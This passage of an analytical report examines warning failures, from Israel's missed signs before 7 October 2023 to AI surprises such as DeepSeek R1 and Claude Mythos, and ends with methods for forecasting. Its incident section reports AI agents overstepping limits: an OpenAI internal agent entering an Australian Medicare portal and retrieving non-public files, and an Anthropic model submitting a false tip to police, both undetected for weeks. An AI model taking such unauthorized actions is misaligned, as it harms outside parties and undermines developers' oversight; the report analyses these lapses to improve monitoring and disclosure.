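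Officers were more willing to believe that Hamas might launch a small attack. Before the Yom Kippur holiday on 24–25 September, some at Southern Command thought a raid on a few outposts was so likely that they recommended striking first. The army refused but sent extra battalions to the border. When no raid came, officers became more confident that Hamas was afraid of them, and the army moved forces away again.

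An earlier warning that seemed to be a false alarm was probably correct. In April 2023 military intelligence warned of danger from Gaza. Nothing happened, and officers concluded that they had wasted resources. During the war, Israel learned from captured documents and prisoners that Hamas had come close to invading that month, as well as in April and October 2022.

### What the devil's advocate warned of

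The head of the devil's advocate unit circulated papers on 21 and 26 September. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* says he also presented his argument at military intelligence's annual strategic assessment on 26 September and at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence the next day. These details come from a letter he wrote two months after the attack, so they rest largely on his own recollection.

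He argued from regional politics that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery. He thought Hamas saw both as fundamental changes in its situation. His forecast contradicted the army's belief that Hamas wanted quiet.

But a confrontation could have meant rocket fire, which Israel had faced many times, rather than an invasion. Hanauer and Connell cite an Israeli news report whose headline quotes him as having imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts". The quoted parts of his warnings don't mention thousands of attackers or the capture of whole villages. A commander who believed him completely might only have repeated the precautions taken before Yom Kippur.

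Preparing for a kidnapping would not have made the army ready for an invasion, but even those precautions could have saved lives. The commander of one of the first battalions to respond on 7 October said that with one hour's warning he could have closed the roads and had all his soldiers equipped and in position.

The prevailing assumption was that Hamas did not want a war and could not carry out a large attack. The devil's advocate challenged the first claim and gave a reason why Hamas might act soon. V had evidence against the second, including the method and scale of the attack. Nobody seems to have combined the two arguments, although together they came much closer to describing what happened than either did alone.

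The army had also set up temporary red cells, small teams asked to re-examine its assumptions about Hamas. At the end of September they largely endorsed the view that Hamas was not seeking escalation, so decision-makers heard support for that view from one of the two groups assigned to doubt it. The red cells' next conclusions were due in November.

### How officers read the last night

Southern Command and the Gaza Division had developed the indicator model with military intelligence and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, to warn of a Nukhba raid. According to Ilnai, the Shin Bet could detect when Nukhba fighters switched on certain SIM cards for Israeli phone networks, which Israeli intelligence regarded as an early sign of a limited raid. The model's most important indicator, however, was the loss of signal from the fighters' phones, because its designers assumed that raiders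 would approach the border through tunnels.

On the evening of 6 October, dozens of the SIM cards came on at once. *Bringing Politics Back In* puts the number in the hundreds. Southern Command's intelligence officer consulted the model and asked Unit 8200 and the Shin Bet about the phones. Both told him the phones were still in range and the fighters were following their normal routine. The officer told Finkelman, who now led Southern Command, that Hamas was on higher alert but he did not understand why.

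In Ilnai's account, the information about the phones was correct but misleading. Most fighters did not yet know they were about to attack. They received their orders around 4 a.m., during prayers in the mosques, and then crossed the border above ground with their phones. The model's main indicator could detect only an approach through tunnels, so its absence was weak evidence against the kind of attack Jericho Wall described. Hanauer and Connell report that nobody had told analysts to look for indicators that Hamas was carrying out that plan.

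Other accounts raise doubts about the phone data. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports the army inquiry's finding that Unit 8200 deliberately did not track lower-ranking fighters. Zitun lists fighters disappearing into tunnels among the signs that officers failed to recognize. If he is right, the main indicator appeared and the officers missed it. The senior officers who were reassured by the lack of further evidence also did not know that a technical system at Unit 8200 had broken down at 11 p.m. and did not work again until 5 a.m.

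The SIM card activation looked routine because Nukhba fighters had done it before, each time for an exercise. But this time they activated far more cards, over a wider area. The earlier exercises were a good reason not to treat an activation by itself as proof of an attack, but they were weaker evidence that one this large was also an exercise.

Officers received at least five warning signs that night, including suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket forces, and found an innocent explanation for each. One explanation was that Hamas was nervous because of leaked reports that Israel might assassinate its leaders. According to the inquiry, nobody assessed the signs together in a structured way, and no single person knew about all of them. Finkelman had said in 2022 that Hamas could achieve surprise by disguising an attack as an exercise, but at about 3 a.m. he assumed he was seeing an exercise.

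The leaders took some precautions, such as sending a special team trained to deal with small incursions. But they did not raise the alert level of the troops guarding the border, partly because Hamas might have noticed and realized Israel was watching the SIM cards. Halevi also told military intelligence to review its evidence and question the assumption that Hamas did not want war. Hanauer and Connell call this the first known request of its kind from a senior leader about Gaza. The devil's advocate had challenged the same assumption in writing 16 days earlier. Finkelman told his staff to meet at 7:30 a.m. to continue the assessment, but the attack began at 6:30.

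### Three accounts of the failure

The army's inquiry, published in February 2025, found "no one who saw or detected any sign of this event in advance", but it also counted at least ten warning signs in the two years before the war. Both can be true only if "this event" means the attack on that particular morning. V gave no date, and the devil's advocate did not describe an invasion. The first finding is still misleading, because Israel had Hamas's plan and V had reported that Hamas was rehearsing it.

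Hanauer and Connell put more weight on the warnings, arguing that Israel had both strategic and tactical warning and that its leaders refused to see connections their analysts had made for them. The evidence is strong for strategic warning but much thinner for tactical warning. One Shin Bet source had said that an attack would come in the week after Yom Kippur, but managers waited for confirmation and did not pass the tip on. The clearest other clues to timing were ambiguous signs on the night before the attack.

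*Bringing Politics Back In* adds the priorities of elected leaders to the explanation for the surprise. In March and July 2023, intelligence chiefs warned Netanyahu that the turmoil over his plan to weaken the courts made Israel look vulnerable and could lead to war. He considered the warnings political interference and signaled that he wanted detailed evidence before hearing more. His coalition's main interest was expanding settlements in the West Bank. A quiet Hamas suited that aim because it weakened the Palestinian Authority, so the coalition's leaders had little reason to question the belief that Hamas was deterred.

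This helps explain why nobody at the top challenged the assumption, but not where it came from. Officers had dismissed Jericho Wall before the coalition took office in December 2022. Nobody told Netanyahu about the SIM cards that night. In 1973, Meir and Dayan asked the questions that Netanyahu did not, and were surprised anyway. The article is partly consistent with this, since it does not claim that politicians caused the intelligence assessment.

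Bar-Joseph blames individuals for much of the failure in 1973. He tells Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, that many people in military intelligence recognized the danger that year but Zeira, their chief, ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. If so, replacing the intelligence chief might have made less difference in 2023 than in 1973.

The inquiries so far cannot settle the question of political leaders' responsibility. A second army panel, on the handling of Jericho Wall, has no authority to examine them. *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) reported on the third anniversary that Israel was still waiting for an independent state commission. A bill to create one has passed its preliminary reading in parliament, according to Walla's *אושר בטרומית*, a Hebrew news bulletin.

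### Where the chain broke

| Evidence | Step that failed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hamas's earlier preparations to invade | Notice | Israel learned how close Hamas had come only during the war |
| Jericho Wall | Interpret, pass on and act | Most senior officers saw a distant ambition, Halevi never heard of it, and the order to prepare led to nothing |
| V's reports | Interpret and pass on | Amidror doubted the scenario, and the top leaders received no clear warning from her in time |
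| The border observers' reports | Interpret | Superiors saw farmers and routine exercises |
| The devil's advocate's papers | Believe | The papers circulated among decision-makers, who kept to their view |
| The SIM cards | Interpret and act | Leaders thought an exercise more likely and left the border troops' alert level unchanged |

V's warning got stuck at the division, but the devil's advocate could reach senior leaders directly. That advantage did not help him persuade them.

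### Having a practice and using it

Israel was surprised despite having both a devil's advocate unit and an indicator model, but this one failure isn't enough to conclude that either practice is useless. Judging that would require knowing how often the unit's earlier warnings were right and how often the model had caught or missed smaller raids.

The Israeli case shows that dissent can circulate without anyone acting on it. The devil's advocate unit did its job by challenging the assumption in front of the right people, but Hanauer and Connell found no sign that anyone acted on the challenge, and they doubt that a larger staff would have persuaded the leaders. The army is nevertheless expanding the unit, which will review nearly all of military intelligence's analysis. A larger staff might have connected the unit's argument with V's evidence, but it would not by itself have made anyone respond.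 The Jerusalem Post reports that the army's inquiry puts more emphasis on recruiting people with broader education and keeping experts in their jobs for longer.

The model failed even though an officer used it promptly, because it was built around tunnels and a limited raid, and nobody had adapted it to the plan that Israel had captured more than a year earlier. A safety organization can look for the same weakness in its own indicators by asking how a development could happen without triggering the most important one. For example, an evaluator that relies mainly on release announcements could miss a dangerous model that a developer uses only internally.

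## Three surprises in AI and where warning broke down

Between January 2025 and September 2026, three developments in AI caught governments or developers unprepared. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled the best American ones. Anthropic announced a model that could break into well-defended software. OpenAI and Anthropic each learned weeks later that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) had acted on an outside website. For each case, we can ask who was surprised, what evidence existed beforehand, which of the five steps of warning failed, and what someone could have done sooner.

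### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. DeepSeek claimed that R1 beat OpenAI's comparable model, o1, on several benchmarks and cost far less to develop than the leading American models. According to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, R1 became the most downloaded app in more than 120 countries within days, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

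Accounts differ on whether AI developers expected DeepSeek's release of R1. According to the Cipher Brief article, it surprised many leading American developers. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, say the release did not shock most AI researchers. In a conversation with Amy Zegart published by the Hoover Institution, the host recalls a meeting where R1 had surprised the China specialists, herself included, but not the people from American AI companies, who had been tracking DeepSeek for a while. One meeting proves little, but it suggests that the people who were surprised could have learned about DeepSeek from others close to them.

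The Hoover Institution summarizes Langan Riekhof and Lin's paper as showing that R1 was "visible for months" in Chinese academic papers, patents and commercial activity. The paper itself claims only that such sources gave real-time indicators of China's "efforts and progress" in AI. It names no academic paper or patent that pointed to R1, and its only citation for the claim is a business school article from March 2025, after R1's release.

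DeepSeek put a preview version of R1 online on 20 November 2024 and released V3, the model it built R1 on, in December. The Cipher Brief adds that Chinese newspapers had profiled the company since 2023, that the research firm SemiAnalysis had written about its abilities several times, and that some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by the fall of 2024. Most of this showed only that DeepSeek was a serious company, but the preview was much stronger evidence because anyone could test it. The claim that there were months of warning is therefore true of Chinese AI in general, and true of R1 for about two months, but the case that the warning came from papers and patents is weak.

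Policymakers interpreted what they saw on the assumption that China could not produce advanced, globally competitive AI. American export controls had cut the country off from the best chips, and outside observers took for granted that progress required better hardware. DeepSeek's engineers instead wrote software that made the most of the specific chips they had. As Langan Riekhof and Lin point out, programmers had known this approach for decades but had mostly dropped it once computing power became cheap. An analyst who asked what good engineers would do with fewer chips might have thought of this approach.

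Langan Riekhof and Lin attribute much of the failure to information not being passed on, since officials seldom talked to the researchers who understood China's progress. American intelligence analysts also faced heavy paperwork before they could contact an American company. Zegart and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, argue in a piece for Fox News that spy agencies never developed a good way to compare foreign technology with America's own because they have always looked abroad. These obstacles were real, but if the reports about the Pentagon are right, some people inside the government already knew about the chatbot, so interpretation probably failed as well. Classified records could change that judgment, because nobody outside government knows what the agencies wrote about DeepSeek in 2024.

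Acting earlier would have taken little work. In November 2024, one tester could have compared DeepSeek's preview with o1 in a few days and sent the officials in charge of export controls a page explaining which of their assumptions the results contradicted. It is less clear what the officials would have done with it. Rice and Zegart call DeepSeek a near miss that is unlikely to give China a lasting advantage, so most of the damage may have come from the shock itself.

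### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to release to the public. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that was 27 years old, and could write working attacks on them. Goldstein reports in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that 99% of the flaws were still open to attack on the day of the announcement. Anthropic gave access to a group of technology companies and builders of critical software so they could start fixing the flaws.

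The Hill's *Anthropic’s Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026) reports that Anthropic briefed senior officials across the US government on what the model could do in attack and defense before it let anyone outside the company use it. The White House began a multi-agency response within days of hearing about the model. But Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI plan, told the newspaper, "The administration was not prepared to deal with this." Some officials had predicted the previous summer that AI progress would level off, and Ball said they were only now realizing that it hadn't.

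They had evidence against that prediction before Anthropic called. At the end of 2025, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI scientists, observed that advanced AI systems were for the first time finding large numbers of unknown software flaws. His observation fairly described the Mythos problem some months before it emerged.

**How big the jump was.** People sometimes say Mythos represents eight months of progress in two. The figure comes from Anthropic's use of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a method from the research group Epoch AI for combining many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's technical reports on Mythos and on a later model, Opus 4.7, contain enough numbers to estimate the jump in three ways. Each starts from Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two months before it announced Mythos.

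| Method | Calculation | Equivalent progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the new trend, if it began with Opus 4.6 | 2 months × 4.28 | 8.6 months |
| Height above the old trend, if Opus 4.6 was on it | 2 months + (5.8 points ÷ 13.6 points a year) | About 7 months |
| Points gained, read from Anthropic's graph | About 8 points ÷ 15.7 points a year | About 6 months |

The largest estimate is the least reliable, because it depends on very few models and on which model the new trend starts with. If progress sped up one model earlier, with Opus 4.5, the new pace was only 1.86 times the old one, so two months at the new pace equal less than four months at the old one.

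There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic included its own internal benchmarks, on which its models may do better than they would on independent ones. The dates may not be comparable either, because Anthropic did not plan a general release of Mythos and so may have announced it at an earlier stage of development than usual. Mythos was also reportedly larger than the Opus models, which could have produced a one-time gain. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos, scored about one point above the old trend, within the margin of error. But it was a weaker model than Mythos, so its score doesn't show that progress at the frontier had slowed again. Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster pace would continue.

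It is reasonable to infer a jump of six or seven months, but not to draw a firm conclusion about the pace afterwards. The exact size of the jump hardly matters for officials who had expected a plateau. Mythos was about five months ahead of the old trend, so a model with the same overall score would have arrived around September 2026 even at the old pace. An overall score is only a rough guide to hacking skill, but the prediction of a plateau would have failed within the year anyway, and the jump gave officials less time to notice.

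In *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready*, Bailey (2026) considers the government partly to blame for its own surprise. In March the defense secretary had designated Anthropic a national security risk, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Bailey argues that a company in that position can't easily tell the government what is coming. The dispute may have made communication worse, but Anthropic still briefed officials, and the dispute doesn't explain the belief in a plateau, which began months earlier. Bailey argues more convincingly that the government could only react because it had no reliable way of its own to follow new abilities as they emerged.

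The administration's reactions were erratic. On 6 May the president's chief economic adviser suggested that developers might have to prove their models safe before release, as drug companies do, but that evening the White House chief of staff backed away from the idea. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes what followed. An executive order in early June set up a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later, the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June.

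The companies that Anthropic warned did better. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos to fix more security bugs in April than it had in the previous 15 months combined. A software company already has staff who fix flaws and a routine for releasing the fixes, so it could act on the warning the day it arrived. The government had to decide all at once who was in charge, what powers it had and what it wanted. Officials received the warning and came to believe it, but the last of the five steps failed because they had no response ready.

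Officials could have settled some of this in 2025, for example by deciding which agency would test a model like Mythos and what result would justify limiting its release. They had little reason to do so while they expected AI to level off. Leicht and Phillips-Robins regard Mythos as a fairly easy case because defenders may have needed only a few weeks' head start. Protection against an AI-designed disease would take much longer to build.

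### The incident reports of mid-2026

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending got into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public files. The agent was an internal model that lacked the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" because the files held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. He called the delay in reporting the incident utterly unacceptable.

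Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the agent's access to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
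| From the email to the prime minister's office learning of it | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

More than half of the 92 days passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. The company found the incident only because it began reviewing old records after its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner to the break-in too.

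OpenAI then took a month to tell anyone in Australia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating and give a full account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings. It eventually wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They opened the message about 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and informed Australia's signals intelligence agency the same day. OpenAI had offered a briefing, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September. The FBI's 2015 warning to the Democratic National Committee similarly started at the help desk.

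The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the incident public on 23 September and announced a taskforce. OpenAI apologized on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI describes the episode as a new kind of cyber incident and promises to work with Australia on how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. Albanese replied that the company had been constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

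Anthropic had a similar lapse. In July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam, and Anthropic took about two months to discover and report it. Fortune reported in October that the police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed the case that month, along with other unintended actions by its models on real websites, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

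Both failures began at the first step, noticing. The developers had all the evidence from the start, but there was too much of it for staff to read. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, so the company would have needed an automatic filter to find the Medicare incident in June. Even a filter that wrongly flagged only one run in a million would produce 2,000 false alarms from two billion runs. Checking them would be a lot of work, but a company of OpenAI's size could do it.

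Frequent checks also shorten the time before anyone notices an incident. Suppose the Wexcombe Institute lets its test agents use the internet and reviews their logs every 90 days. If an incident happens at a random time, staff will find it 45 days later on average, and possibly 90. If they review the logs every week, the average delay falls to three and a half days. The total amount of reading stays the same, because each review covers fewer logs. OpenAI could have avoided the 29-day delay between its finding and its email even more easily, by sending Australia's cybersecurity officials a short message in August with the details to follow.

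### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

The same two developers handled their next major disclosure differently. On 5 December 2026 they announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

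This time the government also had a plan. It had already adopted standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and the new weaknesses do not affect them. A presidential order in June had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish switching, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Because this plan existed, the National Security Agency (NSA) could respond on 2 December by telling the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

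The public warning was much less orderly. On 30 November Anthropic had published separate research about a theoretical attack on some of the post-quantum methods themselves. Two days later the NSA called for haste, while it and two other government bodies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". No one named the affected algorithms. Matishak and Martin, writing that day, could not tell whether the government was referring to Anthropic's published research.

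*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) calls the process messy and confusing. People online speculated that the main encryption methods were broken and that banks would become vulnerable within days or weeks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. By the weekend, a US official was assuring the public that nobody needed to hoard food.

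Some of this was hard to avoid, since a full description of the weaknesses would help attackers. But the government could have said on 2 December that its warning had nothing to do with Anthropic's papers. The companies said so three days later, and saying it earlier would probably not have helped an attacker.

The episode is also too recent and too secret to count as a clear success. "Promptly" is the companies' own word, and they are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't compare their delay with the 29 days in the Medicare case. No one yet knows whether most organizations will switch in time.

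### Different failures, different remedies

| Case | Who already had the evidence | Where the chain failed | A cheap earlier action |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | AI companies, specialist analysts and reportedly some Pentagon staff | Interpret and pass on | Test the November preview and tell the officials responsible for export controls |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic, and then the officials it briefed | Act | Decide in 2025 who would test such a model and who could limit its release |
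| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in its own records | Notice and pass on | Review agents' logs every week and send a short first notice |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | Anthropic and OpenAI, and then the US government | Pass on, to the public only | State on 2 December which research the warning did not concern |

A remedy for one of these failures would have done little for the others. Faster reporting rules would not have changed what officials believed about Chinese engineers, and a team that challenged assumptions about China would not have read OpenAI's logs. Private briefings took place before Mythos was released, as is commonly proposed for avoiding such surprises, but the government still spent nearly three months changing its mind.

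One failure can also cause another. The belief that AI would level off was an unexamined assumption, much like the belief that China needed the best chips, and is the most likely reason nobody had a plan when Anthropic's warning came. If so, the mistake that mattered most in April 2026 was made the previous summer, when an official could have corrected it by asking what the government would do if progress continued.

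The contrast between Mythos and the cryptography disclosure supports this, though it is a comparison of only two cases. A developer privately notified the government both times. In the cryptography case, the government had spent years preparing for the day when someone could break current encryption, because people expected quantum computers to do it eventually. The threat came from something other than quantum computers, but the preparations still applied.

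## Writing down assumptions and scoring forecasts

In the summer of 2025, some American officials expected AI progress to level off, and they had no plan when Mythos Preview appeared. They could have tested their belief at any time by naming a result that would prove it wrong if it came by a certain date. A safety organization can test its own beliefs this way by finding the assumptions its plan depends on, turning them into forecasts, and later scoring those forecasts.

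### From a plan to dated questions

Staff often can't name their organization's prevailing assumption because they take it for granted. They can find assumptions more easily by starting from the plan. For each main activity, they complete the sentence "This makes sense only if..." and write down every answer. They then decide what they would expect to see if each assumption were false, and turn that into a yes-or-no question with a closing date and a rule for settling the answer. Finally, they estimate the probability that the answer will be yes.

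Broad assumptions usually need to be split into separate claims. Before October 2023, for example, the Israeli army's assumption about Hamas combined a belief about what Hamas wanted with a belief about what it could do. If the army had listed the two separately, with the evidence beside each, someone might have noticed that both were in doubt.

A premortem helps find assumptions the list has missed. The psychologist Gary Klein described the method in Harvard Business Review in 2007. The leader tells the team to imagine that the plan has failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, without talking to the others. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have read them all, and the team changes the plan to address the most serious reasons. Staff who would otherwise hesitate to criticize the director's plan can do so because the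 exercise requires it.

The evidence for premortems is weak. Klein relied on a 1989 experiment in which people gave more reasons for an outcome when they imagined that it had definitely happened. The experiment did not test whether thinking of more reasons leads to better plans. But a premortem takes about an hour, and one missed assumption can waste a year's work, so it is worth doing despite the weak evidence.

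In the worked example, the fictional Wexcombe Institute is writing its plan at the end of January. (The example ignores the March release imagined earlier.) The plan assumes that open-weight models will stay well behind restricted models, whose developers keep the weights private and control who can use the models. On Wexcombe's private benchmark of 40 tasks, the best restricted model solves 24 and the best open-weight model solves 9.

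The staff first draft a question about whether anyone will release a new open-weight model that solves 24 tasks by 31 July. In the premortem, one tester imagines that nobody releases a better model, but someone writes software that lets an existing one make hundreds of attempts at each task. Another imagines that thieves post a restricted model's weights online. The draft covers neither case, so the staff reword it to include new software and add a separate question about theft. All the numbers in the table are invented.

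| The plan makes sense only if | Question, closing on 31 July | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models stay well behind restricted ones at finding software flaws | Will an open-weight model, with any publicly available software, solve at least 24 of the 40 tasks? | 15% |
| Developers keep control of restricted models | Will anyone post a restricted model's stolen weights online? | 5% |
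| Maintainers fix flaws soon after hearing of them | Will more than half of the flaws that Wexcombe reports in February and March still be open? | 30% |
| The benchmark still separates strong models from weak ones | Will any model solve at least 36 of the 40 tasks? | 25% |

Each assumption will probably hold, but the plan needs all four. If they were independent, the chance that all four hold would be 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.75, or about 42%. The true figure is probably a little higher, because fast progress could make both the first and last assumptions false. Even so, some part of the plan will probably need to change by July.

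Five members of staff produce the 15% estimate. They first look at how often open-weight models have matched leading restricted models within six months. This happened for one of the last eight, which suggests about 12%. They then look at the trend in scores. The best open-weight model solved 3 tasks a year ago and solves 9 now. By the end of July, the best will solve 12 if open-weight models gain another 6 tasks a year, or about 16 if scores triple every year. Both are well short of 24, but trends in AI have sped up before. The five then privately write down estimates of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 35%, and Wexcombe uses the median, 15%.

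This is much higher than the 1% a month used earlier to calculate false alarms, or about 6% over six months. That calculation was for a model that matches the best frontier model at the time of its release. Here the target is January's best model, which will not improve while the others catch up. People can argue for a long time about whether open-weight models will "catch up" without noticing that they mean different things by it.

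### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist who proposed it in 1950. For a yes-or-no question,

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Some tournaments also add the squared error for "no", which doubles every score.

Suppose that by 31 July no open-weight model has solved 24 tasks, but more than half of the reported flaws are still open. Wexcombe had given these events probabilities of 15% and 30%.

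| Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | (0.15 − 0)² = 0.0225 |
| 30% | 1 | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 |
| Average | | 0.256 |

Someone who knew nothing could score 0.25 by answering 50% to every question. Wexcombe did slightly worse, but two forecasts are far too few to judge it by.

Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 15% and says so, the expected score is 0.1275. Saying 0% to sound decisive worsens it to 0.15, and saying 50% to be safe worsens it to 0.25.

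The difference in score between forecasts of 15% and 0% is small, which makes it hard to tell good forecasters of rare events from bad ones. It would probably take around 90 independent questions of this kind to distinguish the honest forecaster's lead from chance. The British Foreign Office researcher who denied every year that war was coming would also have scored well. If he gave war no chance in each of 48 years and was wrong twice, his average Brier score was 0.042. A colleague who said 4% every year would have scored 0.040. An organization should therefore look separately at its forecasts of the events that would hurt it most. It will also learn faster if it adds questions that close within weeks and could easily go either way.

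### What the Good Judgment Project found

People can get better at forecasting. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of questions about world events, such as whether a head of government would leave office by a certain date. They could revise their answers until each question closed. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams, so they could measure the effect of each.

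The training took less than an hour and taught people to start with how often similar events had happened, average different estimates and watch for common biases. Over the four years, trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones. Teams shared information and questioned each other's reasoning. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner say teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year.

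The third change was tracking, which meant that after the first year the researchers put the most accurate 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, in teams together. According to the book, they became about 50% more accurate. This figure is harder to interpret because the researchers chose these people for their results instead of assigning them at random. Their talent, the knowledge that they had been picked, and their excellent teammates could each have helped.

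The project's winning entries also relied on statistical pooling of members' judgments. Most of the project's questions closed within about a year and concerned events with many precedents. Few capability shifts have close precedents, so a safety organization should expect smaller gains.

Wexcombe could still give everyone the hour of training, let staff write down their estimates privately before discussing them, and keep each person's scores. It could also ask an AI system for a forecast. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the lead had been about 20 points. The choice of bot matters, since a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten.

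### How well people have forecast AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, asked 169 experts and superforecasters about dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By September 2025, when the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The paper gives the average probabilities that experts and superforecasters had each assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

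| Result that AI reached | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI in all four cases, the superforecasters by more. The four results are not independent, because faster progress in AI would raise all of them, and events with a 9% chance sometimes happen. Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general, since both expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than the world had achieved by 2024.

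Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend. A small organization should therefore first write down what the current trend implies, then ask anyone whose forecast differs to explain why.

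People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. Near the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast AI developments that year. Most had some professional or academic experience with AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
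|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
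| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were about right on most benchmarks, far too low on revenue and too high on public concern. The starting figure for revenue was already out of date, but that accounts for only part of that error. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold.

Among the benchmarks, the forecasts were most clearly wrong on Cybench, which measures a skill close to the one Wexcombe worries about. Of the forecasters who explained their answers, some had not extended the existing trend, and others thought developers would avoid reporting high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. That reasoning was plausible, but extending the trend would have made their forecasts more accurate.

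Forecasts can also overestimate the speed of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. Both had helped write the scenario, so they were grading their own work, but they still found that it had predicted progress too fast.

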